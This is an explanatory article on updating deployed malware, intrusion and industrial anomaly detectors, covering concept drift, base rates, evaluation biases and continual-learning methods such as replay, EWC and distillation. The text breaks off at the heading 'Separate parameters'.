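# Updating learned security models after deployment: continual learning and its missing safety guarantees

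## What a learned security model is and how it is put into operation

A learned security model, or detector, is software that labels files, network traffic or sensor readings as normal or malicious. A training algorithm derives its rules from past data, so nobody writes them by hand. Antivirus companies use detectors to screen programs before they run, and network teams use them to find intrusions. In power plants and waterworks, a detector can warn operators that someone may be interfering with pumps or valves.

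The simplest way to run a detector is as a static model, which keeps the same parameters (the numbers that training produced) and the same alarm threshold until someone releases a new version. Attackers' tools and normal activity change over time, which researchers call concept drift, so a static model tends to lose accuracy. An update, meaning any change to a deployed detector's parameters or thresholds, may restore that accuracy. But training on new data can erase what the model learned from old data, and an attacker who can influence the new data can influence the model. Operators of critical systems therefore want to know what an updated detector will still catch before they rely on it. How well anyone can predict this depends on how the detector works and what the update changes.

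### Three kinds of detector

A malware classifier scores how likely a file is to be malicious. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, built a public example from about 3.2 million files. Their software turns each file into a list of 2,568 numbers without running the file. The numbers record properties such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, which suspicious text strings it contains and what digital signatures it carries. A learning program called LightGBM then builds many decision trees, whose combined output is the score.

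The training labels came from VirusTotal, which scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues labeled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if no product flagged it when it was rescanned at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded the rest. The classifier therefore learns to reproduce the settled verdicts of antivirus products, and its test scores don't cover the doubtful files.

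A network intrusion detector takes in traffic, often as flows, which are records of each connection's endpoints, duration and volume. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) divides these systems into misuse-based, anomaly-based and hybrid. A misuse-based system matches traffic against signatures of known attacks, so it is precise on those attacks but fails on new variants. An anomaly-based system models the network's ordinary behaviour and flags departures from it. It can therefore catch previously unknown attacks, but it raises more false alarms.

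Anomaly detectors for industrial processes apply the same idea to sensor readings and to the states of pumps and valves. According to *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), many of them learn expected behaviour, compare it with observations and convert the deviation into a score and then an alarm. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes a common design that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. After training on normal operation, the network rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly. At each moment, the detector finds the largest gap between any signal's real and rebuilt values. It raises an alarm only if that gap exceeds a threshold at every moment in a short window, so a single spike does not trigger it. A longer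 window reduces false alarms, but it delays the warning and makes a brief attack more likely to go undetected.

An alarm from this kind of detector means only that the readings are unusual. A worn valve or a new production schedule can also cause unusual readings.

### From training data to a running detector

Engineers usually split their data into three parts. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters on the first part. Engineers use the second part, the validation data, to decide when to stop training and where to set the alarm threshold. They reserve the third part, the test data, for a final estimate of performance. Then they install the model and its threshold together.

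*From Patterns to Threats* (2026) follows this order for an anomaly detector in cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment). The researchers trained the detector for at most 75 passes through the data, stopping early after seven passes without improvement, and kept the best parameters. They then calculated the reconstruction error for every validation observation and chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm). They did not use the test data to choose the threshold. A threshold tuned on the test data would give an inflated score that the detector might never match in service.

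Security data should also be split into training and test sets by date. Joyce and colleagues trained their malware classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12 weeks. A random split would have mixed old and new files in both sets, making the results a poor guide to how the classifier would handle next month's malware. The classifier caught 94.48% of the malicious test files while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign ones, but Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

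### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal events that raise one. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, and it does not depend on the detector.

Suppose a network produces 10 million events a day and 10 of them are attacks, a base rate of one in a million. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 10,000 false alarms on the 9,999,990 normal events. Even if it caught all 10 attacks, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

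The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

When the base rate of attacks, b, is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, f. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a small computer installation that has a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of alarms are real. If detection drops to 70%, the share is still about 58%. If instead the false-alarm rate rises to 0.1%, the share falls to around 2%. Axelsson feared that staff would then learn to ignore the alarm. His inputs were assumptions, as he acknowledged, but the conclusion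 holds wherever attacks are rare. *BARS* (2026) gives a modern example in which a 1% false-alarm rate on 10 million benign flows a day produces about 100,000 false alerts.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre. Staff there faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. Nearly half were benign triggers, meaning that the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. At least another 27% were failed attack attempts. Four of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from the network alerts at all. These alerts came from hand-written rules at a single, unusually open site, so the percentages may not transfer to learned detectors elsewhere. Benign triggers still matter, because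 they waste analysts' time even though the detector was right about what happened.

The same false-alarm rate can be harmless where events are few. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, considers an industrial detector that scores one sample every 30 seconds. It makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms daily. Blakely fixed this alarm budget before seeing any results, then measured how much each of 11 detectors caught within it. Detection within a fixed budget seems a better guide for an operator than the F1 score, which depends on how many attacks the validation data contain, usually far more than occur in service.

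The results also show that a detector's detection rate can differ greatly between systems. Blakely applied the same kinds of simulated attack to a simulated chemical process and to recorded data from a real sodium test loop. When the attack added an artificial oscillation to flow readings, the best classical statistical detector flagged every affected sample on the simulator but only 6% on the real loop. When the attack replaced live readings with old, normal ones, every family of detector scored zero on both. The classical detectors easily caught several other attacks in both settings. But the test period lay inside the training period, so even these figures don't show how well a detector works on data recorded after its training.

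### Inside an operational technology site

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the usual arrangement. At the lowest level, sensors measure quantities such as temperature, pressure or the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker. This loop repeats continuously, in cycles that last from milliseconds to minutes. Supervisory computers collect data from many controllers, display it to human operators and send new targets back to the controllers. A database called the historian stores the record. The company's business network is outside this system but is often connected to it so that managers can follow production.

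Kravchik and colleagues write that the attack detector typically sits in the control segment, alongside the supervisory computers and the historian. There it can compare signals from across the plant, but it relies on the data the controllers send. If an attacker falsifies a sensor's output, the controller and the detector both receive the false value. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models themselves for local anomaly detection, and companies can also analyse plant data on the business network, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners.

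Office information security programmes typically put confidentiality first. For operational technology (OT), NIST ranks safety first, then availability, integrity and confidentiality, because the equipment can injure people and other services may depend on it. In one of NIST's examples, a utility loses the communications link it uses to supervise its grid. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a blackout that affects water treatment and oil refining.

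Ordinary computer maintenance is difficult under these conditions. Rebooting a machine may be unacceptable while the process is running. Operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and NIST expects them to test software changes thoroughly and introduce them gradually. Components last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five in office computing, and may not have enough spare memory or computing power to run added security software.

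False alarms have physical consequences here too, since they can distract operators or lead to an unnecessary shutdown. Three a day is probably tolerable if an engineer spends ten minutes checking a screen for each one, but not if each one stops the plant.

### The range of possible updates

Updates differ in how much of the detector they alter and in whether engineers get a finished version to examine before it goes live.

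| Update | What changes | Fixed version to test before use? |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The alarm level only | Yes |
| Scheduled full retraining | All parameters, learned afresh; usually the threshold too | Yes |
| Incremental training | Existing parameters, adjusted on a new batch of data | Yes, if engineers freeze the result before release |
| Learning from every example | Parameters, continuously | No, unless engineers release separate snapshots |

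The smallest change to a deployed model is a new threshold. *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic* (2026) describes a procedure that selects a separate threshold for one particular context in a detector that monitors industrial network traffic. It picks the threshold with the fewest false alarms on validation data, provided that the detection of attack campaigns falls by no more than a set tolerance. Engineers can therefore check beforehand how much detection they would give up for fewer false alarms. A new threshold does not improve the underlying scores, so if attacks and normal operation receive similar scores, changing the threshold only trades false alarms against missed attacks.

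In full retraining, engineers assemble a new dataset, usually with old and recent material, and train, validate and test a replacement model. This takes the most computing and requires them to keep the old data. Incremental training adjusts the existing model's parameters on recent data, which takes less computing but carries more risk of losing earlier knowledge. Both methods produce a fixed version that engineers can compare with the old one on the same attacks before putting it into service. They can also go back to the old version if the new one performs poorly. An automated pipeline that installs each new model as soon as training ends skips this comparison.

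A retrained anomaly detector has to be tested on attacks as well as on how well it predicts normal readings, which are plentiful. In a case study of one industrial detector, *Where Does Detection Fail?* found that better prediction of normal behaviour did not determine how well the detector separated attacks from it. Changing the model lowered average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank attacks above normal data, from 0.573 to 0.452 under one protocol for the normal reference and raised it to 0.593 under another.

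Learning from every example is the most responsive option and has a long history. Dorothy Denning's 1987 general model of intrusion detection kept a historical profile for each user, compared new audit records with it, reported anomalies and updated the profile when necessary. Early anomaly detectors that followed this model were already updating their profiles of normal behaviour while in service. Such detectors are difficult to test because their parameters may change within hours of an engineer examining them. A threshold that adjusts itself continuously causes the same difficulty, even though the model behind it never changes. Engineers can instead let a copy learn in the background, freeze it from time to time and release the frozen version after testing it. The live detector then lags behind the newest data by however long the test takes.

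## Concept drift and why static models lose accuracy

A detector learns from existing data but has to classify files and readings that arrive later. The argument for updating it after deployment has three premises: the data change over time, the change lowers accuracy, and an update restores it. Most of the evidence concerns Android malware, because researchers have large collections of dated apps to test on.

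### Kinds of drift

Let x be the input to a detector, such as an app's permissions or a minute of sensor readings, and let y be the correct label, benign or malicious. The joint probability P(x, y) describes how often each combination occurs. Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025), in *CITADEL*, define concept drift as a difference in this probability between two points in time:

P₁(x, y) ≠ P₂(x, y), where P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

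P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input. Covariate drift is a change in P(x). For example, a new version of Android can lead every developer to use different system functions. Covariate drift lowers a detector's accuracy only if its rule works badly on the inputs that have become common.

In real concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input should now get a different label. For example, if criminals start using a remote-support tool that only help desks used before, the program's files stay identical, but its presence on a computer becomes more suspicious. Labels can also change without any change in behaviour. If antivirus companies decide that an aggressive advertising library counts as malware, apps containing it that were labelled benign are now labelled malicious.

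The class frequencies, P(y), can change while malicious and benign inputs each look the same as before. If a gang triples its output of a known trojan, the detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, but a larger share of the alarms is real. P(y|x) also changes, because it depends on P(y) through Bayes' theorem, so these categories overlap.

Finally, a new class of attack may appear. A detector that only labels inputs as malicious or benign needs no new label for a new malware family, but the family's samples fall in a region where the training data had few or no examples. The detector still scores these samples, but its training and testing give little reason to trust the scores. A classifier that identifies each sample's family has a bigger problem, because it has no correct label to assign.

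### Natural drift, attackers' responses and adversarial examples

Some drift would happen even if nobody ran a detector. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, describe an Android adware family called Airpush. Its 2014 version used a timer to push a notification every 24 hours. After Android 8.0 restricted background activity, a later version instead relied on system broadcasts and kept the device awake. The adverts were still unwanted, but a detector that depended on the timer would no longer have found it. Zheng and colleagues call this natural drift, which includes any change that malware authors make without knowing how the detector works.

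Attackers also change their methods because detectors catch them. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, an Android trojan that evades analysis by obfuscating its manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components.

Natural drift and attackers' responses look much alike in a dataset, so the cause of a falling score is seldom clear. The distinction matters more for prediction, because an archive of old malware records how attackers responded to the detectors of the time and can't show how they would respond to a new one. Estimates based on archived data therefore probably understate the decline of a widely used detector that attackers can buy and test against. Updating the detector may also prompt attackers to change their methods again.

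An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters, using knowledge of the model, until the model gives the wrong answer. A detector can be vulnerable to such inputs on the day its training ends, even if new data match the training data perfectly. Retraining on last month's files won't necessarily remove the weakness, since those files may contain no adversarial examples. Poisoning, where an attacker manipulates the training data, is another separate problem.

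### How much the data change

The LAMDA benchmark covers a longer period than any other Android malware dataset that Haque, Hossain and colleagues compare it with. They collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, omitting 2015 for lack of usable entries. About 370,000 of the apps are malicious, meaning at least four antivirus engines flagged them. The researchers represented each app as 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera or calls a restricted function.

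Malware families come and go quickly in these data. Of the 635 families in the 2019 sample, 259 had not appeared in any earlier year. Only ten families appear in every year up to 2024. Several of the ten, including Airpush, kept fairly stable features, while others, such as Umpay, changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018.

Haque and colleagues also compared features between years using Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It rose with the gap between years and reached 7.0 between 2014 and 2025. Part of that rise may come from how they built the collection. They aimed for 50,000 malicious apps a year but found only 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. If the comparison pooled malicious and benign apps, the 2025 features come almost entirely from benign apps, whereas 45% of the 2014 apps were malicious. The turnover of malware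 families is better evidence of drift because it doesn't depend on the ratio of malicious to benign apps.

A detector can stay accurate when its inputs shift if it makes little use of the features that changed. For this reason, a drift alarm that reacts to any shift in the inputs can fire when nothing is wrong.

### What the change costs

For years, a common way of testing detectors hid how much accuracy they lost to drift. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) noted that published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers reached 0.99, which seemed to leave little room for improvement. They argued that two biases commonly inflated such scores. They built a framework to remove both biases and tested it on three published classifiers and 129,000 apps spanning more than three years.

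Temporal bias comes from ignoring dates when splitting the data. Suppose a new malware family appears in June and produces 500 similar apps. A random split that puts 80% of apps in the training set will put about 400 of them there and about 100 in the test set. The model then recognises the 100 easily. In deployment, the first of those apps would have arrived before anyone had a labelled example, so the test measures a situation that could never occur. Spatial bias comes from a test set with an unrealistic mix of apps, such as one that is half malware.

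Haque and colleagues kept the years apart in their LAMDA tests. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the final month of each year as a baseline test, and then ran the unchanged models on later apps. They repeated every experiment five times. The results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method, were:

| Test apps from | F1 | Malicious apps missed | False-alarm rate |
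|---|---|---|---|
| Final months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three models, including a neural network, ended with F1 scores between 42% and 48%, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. Misses rose steeply while false alarms became rarer. Haque and colleagues suggest that benign apps behave more consistently over time. The models may also have flagged fewer apps of every kind because fewer resembled the 2013 and 2014 malware they were tuned to. Either way, the operator of such a detector would notice little, because a drop in alerts could also mean there was less malware.

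Three features of the study design affect how far the size of the decline can be trusted. The baseline is slightly inflated because the models were trained on apps from most of 2014, then tested on apps from the end of 2013. The figures for 2018–2025 give each year equal weight, so the 23 malicious apps of 2025 count as much as the 46,355 of 2020. F1 also depends heavily on class frequencies, even when a detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. A detector that catches 35.9% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 1.3%, LightGBM's averages for those years, would have an F1 of about 52% on a test set that is half malware. On the 2025 sample, it would catch about eight malicious apps and raise about 580 false alarms, for an F1 below 3%.

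These problems don't explain the sharp fall between 2016 and 2017, when the sample still contained more than 21,000 malicious apps. The decline after that wasn't steady, so a detector's age alone is a poor guide to how much accuracy it has lost. F1 was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, then dropped again between 2023 and 2024. On API Graph, an older dataset, the same kind of model trained on 2012 apps scored 86% on apps from 2013, 67% on those from 2014 and 68% on those from 2015 to 2018.

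Two papers from an overlapping group of researchers add yearly figures for older detectors: Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *Moirae*, and Zeng, Xian and colleagues (2026), in *MARD*. Each presents a new system based on large language models and compares it with earlier methods. One of these is CL-Malware, by Yizheng Chen, Zhoujie Ding and David Wagner, in which analysts label the apps that the model is least sure about and the model then trains on them. Another is DroidEvolver, which updates itself by treating its own predictions as labels. The published results for 2021 disagree:

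| | *Moirae* | *MARD* |
|---|---|---|
| Apps sampled, 2011–2021 | 16,216 | 14,090 |
| Antivirus flags needed to count as malicious | 10 or more | More than 10 |
| Training years for the older methods | 2011–2016 | Not stated for the yearly test |
| Updates between test years | None described | Unclear |
| CL-Malware's accuracy in 2021 | 61.5% | 71.4% |
| DroidEvolver's F1 in 2021 | 60.2% | 13.6% |

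The ten-point gap for CL-Malware might come from the different samples. DroidEvolver's recall of 8.00% and F1 of 13.56% in the MARD test would fit it catching four of 50 malicious apps and raising five false alarms, although larger counts in the same proportions would fit too. If the yearly samples were that small, chance could explain some of the CL-Malware gap, but it could not plausibly explain DroidEvolver's 47-point difference. That difference suggests that the two experiments trained or updated the older methods differently.

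Both papers report a decline. In the *Moirae* experiment, CL-Malware's accuracy fell from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021. The researchers appear to have trained it once and never updated it, although its inventors designed it for regular updates. If so, the drop shows how a static model declines. The *MARD* figures are harder to use because it is unclear whether the methods received new labels each year. They could show what happens without updates or how little updates helped.

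### Whether an update restores accuracy

Haque, Kamol and colleagues tested CL-Malware, which they call Chen-AL, with its updates running. It reached an F1 of 92.4% on the seven-year API Graph dataset but only 43% on LAMDA and 30% on another dataset that spans 12 years. Their own method, CITADEL, scored 93.5%, 77.7% and 44.9% on the same three datasets. CITADEL also learns from unlabelled apps by training on randomly altered copies of those it classifies with at least 95% confidence, using its predictions as the labels.

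So whether an update restores accuracy depends heavily on the method and the data, and a regularly updated detector can evidently still perform badly. The 43% is even slightly below the 47% that an unchanged LightGBM model averaged on LAMDA's later years. This doesn't show that updating did harm, because the two experiments used different models and may have averaged over different periods. The scarcity of malware in 2024 and 2025 could also have lowered both scores.

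*TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the earlier framework, supports a similar conclusion. In its experiments, classifiers did not always remain consistent over time, even with retraining. One possible reason is that a detector can lose accuracy between updates, as Zheng and colleagues point out, so a good score just after one update may hide weeks of poor detection before the next. The time needed to label samples also limits retraining. Haque and colleagues cite an estimate that an analyst can review about 80 samples a day, compared with more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps a month.

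Even with unlimited labelling, training on recent data helps only if the next attacks resemble the recent ones. That is likely when a malware family spreads gradually through many variants, but much less likely when an attacker designs something new for a single target.

### Drift in industrial processes

There is less evidence from industrial sites. Kravchik and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets recorded on the same testbed at different times. The process had drifted so much that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data, and retraining solved the problem. They also describe a model that predicts the flow of material in an industrial boiler, which its developers retrained to cope with drift because workers didn't feed the boiler in a standardised way.

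Drift usually causes a different kind of error here than in malware detection. When normal operation changes, an anomaly detector tends to raise false alarms on the new readings. Staff will notice these quickly, whereas an ageing malware classifier misses malware without alerting anyone. They may respond by raising the threshold until the alarms stop, but the detector then misses subtle attacks.

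Some processes may be so predictable that a static model suffices and updating it would improve little. Kravchik and colleagues used SWaT, a dataset of 51 sensor and actuator signals from a scaled-down water treatment plant, recorded over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. They rescaled each signal to a range of −0.5 to 0.5. They usually set the alarm threshold at 0.2, but found they could lower it to 0.05, a twentieth of the normal range, without causing any false alarms.

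Eleven days, though, is too short to include a change of season, a replaced pump or a year of wear on a valve, and a testbed has no customers whose demand for water varies. The SWaT result shows that a static model can work under stable conditions. A plant's operators could check how long those conditions last there by running an old model on their archived readings and counting the false alarms. This would show little about whether the model still catches attacks, because most plants' records contain few attacks or none.

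### Whether recent AI-assisted attacks are new

Another objection is that attackers mostly reuse old methods, so a static detector may remain useful for longer than the drift literature implies. Reports from late 2026 on attackers' use of AI offer some support. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it found nothing new in the weaknesses attackers exploited and judged that the tools gave typical attackers no extra capability. Attacks had instead become faster, larger in scale, more persistent and cheaper (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Earlier that month, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had attributed the growing risk to long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’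 in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

This counts against the idea that AI has already produced a wave of new attack classes. It doesn't rule out drift, because attacks on known weaknesses can still produce unfamiliar inputs. An intrusion detector classifies traffic, and an automated agent that tries known weaknesses faster and for longer than a person produces traffic with different timing and volume. This could make the attacks easier to detect, or harder if the agent spreads its attempts across many addresses.

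Defenders change the data as well. Horne said major technology providers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. New software versions can change what normal activity looks like, so an anomaly detector might need updating even if attackers do nothing new.

The agency's assessment may not hold for long. NCSC's December 2026 post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warns that the unrelenting progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Greater capability makes new kinds of attack more plausible, but it is not yet evidence that such attacks are reaching detectors.

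### Detectors that may last longer without retraining

A detector might lose less accuracy to drift if it relied more on what malware does and less on how the code is written. Both versions of Airpush, for example, fetch adverts from a web address and keep displaying them through a background service, and another adware family, Hiddad, does much the same. Zheng and colleagues tried to make detectors rely on such shared behaviour with a training method called TIF. It divides the training apps by date and encourages the model to learn in the same way from apps of the same class in every period, so a clue that worked only in 2014 gets less weight. On a ten-year dataset, TIF slowed the decline, especially early in deployment, but did not stop it.

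Moirae uses language models that were not trained specifically for malware detection. The system runs each app in an emulator for two minutes and records the screens, the user's possible interactions and the calls to Android functions. Three language-model agents examine this evidence separately, and a fourth gives the verdict. Without retraining, Moirae's accuracy stayed between roughly 87% and 92% in each year from 2017 to 2021. In 2021 it was about 91%, compared with 61.5% for CL-Malware.

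Although Moirae's accuracy stayed stable, its recall on malicious apps fell to about 77% in 2021, which Zeng and colleagues attribute mainly to malicious behaviour that the short run did not trigger. Their overall figures imply that only about 25% of Moirae's test apps were malicious, against about 50% for CL-Malware. With 25% malicious apps, labelling every app benign would give 75% accuracy, and missing another 8% of the malicious apps would lower accuracy by only two points.

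Comparing detection and false-alarm rates avoids most of this problem. Across all five years, Moirae caught 83% of malicious apps and CL-Malware caught 86%. The published figures imply false-alarm rates of about 9% and 16% respectively. Moirae is therefore somewhat better overall, but by less than the headline accuracies suggest. Even a 9% false-alarm rate would be far too high for screening large numbers of apps.

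The test apps were also probably not as new to Moirae as they were to the older methods. Its language models appeared years after 2021, and their training text very likely included public analyses of malware from the test years. Even if the models hadn't memorised individual apps, general knowledge of the scams and Android functions common after 2016 would help them, and a classifier trained only on apps from 2011 to 2016 had no access to that knowledge. Zeng and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. The comparison may contain the temporal bias that Pendlebury and colleagues warned about, introduced through the language models' pretraining. The same doubt applies to MARD, whose F1 stayed above 84% over the same years.

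A fairer test would use only apps that first appeared after the language models' training data ended. It would also use the same language models throughout, because replacing one can change the detector considerably. When Zeng and colleagues kept the evidence-gathering agents the same and changed only the model that gives the verdict, recall on one dataset ranged from 84% to 93%. An operator who switches to a vendor's newer language model is therefore updating the detector and needs to check what the new version misses.

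## Continual learning and the problem of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a detector on recent attacks makes it miss many older ones. Continual learning means trying to train on new data without this loss. Of the many methods, keeping some old examples and training on them again is the simplest and has the best results in security tests. An operator therefore has to decide how much old data to keep, and whether it would be easier to keep all of it and retrain from scratch.

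### Continual learning and other ways of updating

In continual learning, a model trains on a sequence of datasets D₁, D₂, … . At step t, the training program receives the new dataset Dₜ, the model's current parameters and a limited store of information about earlier datasets. It produces new parameters and an updated store, which can contain old examples, a copy of the previous model or a record of which parameters mattered most. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as the lowest average loss over every dataset so far, while the store stays within a memory budget and forgetting stays below a set limit.

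Suppose an antivirus company has a detector trained on labelled files from January to June, and July's files arrive. Full retraining, which this literature calls joint training, would use all seven months of files. Continual learning would use July's files and perhaps 1,000 stored older ones. Online learning would adjust the detector after each labelled July file or small batch. Test-time adaptation would use the unlabelled files the detector is classifying, for example by recalculating the averages the network uses to rescale its inputs.

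Online learning concerns when a model is updated. It includes no method against forgetting, as *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022) points out, but engineers can add one. Theorists usually judge online learning by regret, the extra loss compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, which doesn't measure forgetting. Test-time adaptation aims only at accuracy on the current inputs. It has no correct labels to check against, so a run of unfamiliar attack traffic could shift the model towards treating that traffic as normal.

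### New data and new classes

In the domain-incremental setting, the inputs change but the possible labels stay the same, as when a detector sorts each month's files into malicious and benign. In the class-incremental setting, the list of labels grows. For example, a classifier that names malware families has to tell each new family apart from all the old ones.

An antivirus company can face both problems. One model classifies files as malicious or benign, and a second identifies the malware's family so that an analyst knows what to expect. Researchers also test an easier, task-incremental setting, in which outside information limits the possible classes. For example, if an analyst already knows that a file is ransomware, the classifier only has to choose among ransomware families.

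Good results in one setting are weak evidence of good results in another, because new data doesn't always retrain a model on its earlier task. A binary detector updated on July's malware is still being trained to separate malware from benign software, as it was in January, whereas a family classifier updated only on five new families gets no training on the other 50.

### Why training on new data overwrites old knowledge

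A neural network stores what it learns in one shared set of parameters, so the same parameters affect its answers on January's files and July's. Training measures the model's loss, a number that grows with its errors, on the current examples. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. If the current examples are all new, the gradient contains no information about the old ones, so nothing prevents an update from ruining performance on them.

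Forgetting can occur even in a model with one parameter, w. Suppose the loss on old data is w², so training on that data has left w at 0. The loss on new data is (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on the new data moves w to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49. As w approaches 1, the new loss falls from 1 toward 0 and the old loss rises from 0 toward 1.

Class-incremental training can also make a classifier less likely to predict old families. For each example, training typically raises the score of the correct class and lowers the scores of the others. If an update contains only new families, an old family is never the correct class, so training keeps lowering its score.

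Models that don't use gradients can forget too. Amalapuram, Channappayya and Tamma, in *Augmented Memory Replay-based Continual Learning Approaches for Network Intrusion Detection*, found that random forests, which combine many decision trees, forgot more than neural networks, especially on rare attacks. But forgetting isn't always severe. *FDM* (2026) reports a test in which classifiers learned new malware families from images made from the files' bytes. Two image networks lost about half a percentage point of accuracy, and two tree-based models lost about two points.

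### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure takes the best accuracy the model ever had on an earlier dataset and subtracts its present accuracy on the same dataset. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, set any negative result to zero:

forgetting on dataset j = max(0, best past accuracy on j − present accuracy on j)

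If a detector once scored 97% on January's files and now scores 82%, its forgetting on those files is 15 percentage points. Researchers average this figure over all earlier datasets.

A model that never learns anything new forgets nothing, so a useful method must score low on a second measure as well as on forgetting. Ariffin and colleagues use intransigence, the accuracy of a jointly trained model minus that of the continually trained one.

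When attacks are rare, a detector can forget all of them with little loss of accuracy. It is therefore safer to measure forgetting by the detection rate for each kind of attack, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Even then, an average doesn't show which individual attacks are negative flips, meaning attacks that the old model caught and the new one misses.

### Methods for limiting forgetting

#### Replay

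After each update, the training program saves some examples from the data it just used. At the next update, it trains on them together with the new data, so the gradient again reflects old attacks as well as new ones. When the storage for these examples is full, the program uses a rule to choose which ones to drop.

That rule matters in security because some attack types are far more common than others. In one intrusion dataset that Amalapuram and colleagues used, the most common attack has 2.1 million more examples than the rarest. A random sample would contain almost no examples of the rare attacks. Their method counts how often each class has appeared in the whole stream and usually drops examples of the most common class first.

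Some operators can't keep old data, perhaps for privacy reasons. They can instead use generative replay, in which a second model learns to produce artificial examples that resemble the old data. How well this works depends on how realistic the examples are, and an artificial network flow may combine values that would not occur together in a real connection.

#### Penalties on changing important parameters

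Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores no old examples. It estimates how much each parameter mattered for the old data and makes important parameters costly to change:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L_new is the loss on the new data, and θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the previous update. Fᵢ is the importance of parameter i, based on the Fisher information. To estimate it, the program runs old examples through the old model, computes how strongly a small change in parameter i would affect the log probability of the label, squares the result and averages over the examples. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, synaptic intelligence, adds up each parameter's importance during training and so avoids the separate calculation.

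In the one-parameter example, the old value is 0, so the penalty is k × w². Training now minimises (w − 1)² + k × w². Setting the derivative, 2(w − 1) + 2kw, to zero gives w = 1/(1 + k).

| Penalty strength k | Final w | Loss on old data, w² | Loss on new data, (w − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

With k = 9, the model keeps nearly all its old performance but learns little from the new data. Researchers call this the stability-plasticity trade-off, where stability means keeping old knowledge and plasticity means the ability to learn.

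With k = 1, the penalty equals the old loss, so the result is the same as joint training on both datasets. A real penalty only approximates the old loss, and the approximation gets less reliable as the parameters move away from their old values. The example is also pessimistic because no single value of w suits both datasets, while a network with many parameters may have settings that work well on both. If joint training finds such a setting and continual training doesn't, the failure comes from the training method rather than the size of the network.

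#### Distillation

Distillation preserves the old model's answers and lets the parameters change freely. In a method called learning without forgetting, the program runs the old model on the new examples and records the probability it gives to each class. The program then trains the updated model to match both the examples' correct labels and those probabilities.

Training an updated model to match the old model's answers requires no old data, because those answers are recorded only for new inputs. But if July's traffic looks nothing like January's attacks, matching the answers on July's traffic does little to preserve the old model's ability to recognise those attacks.

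#### Separate parameters

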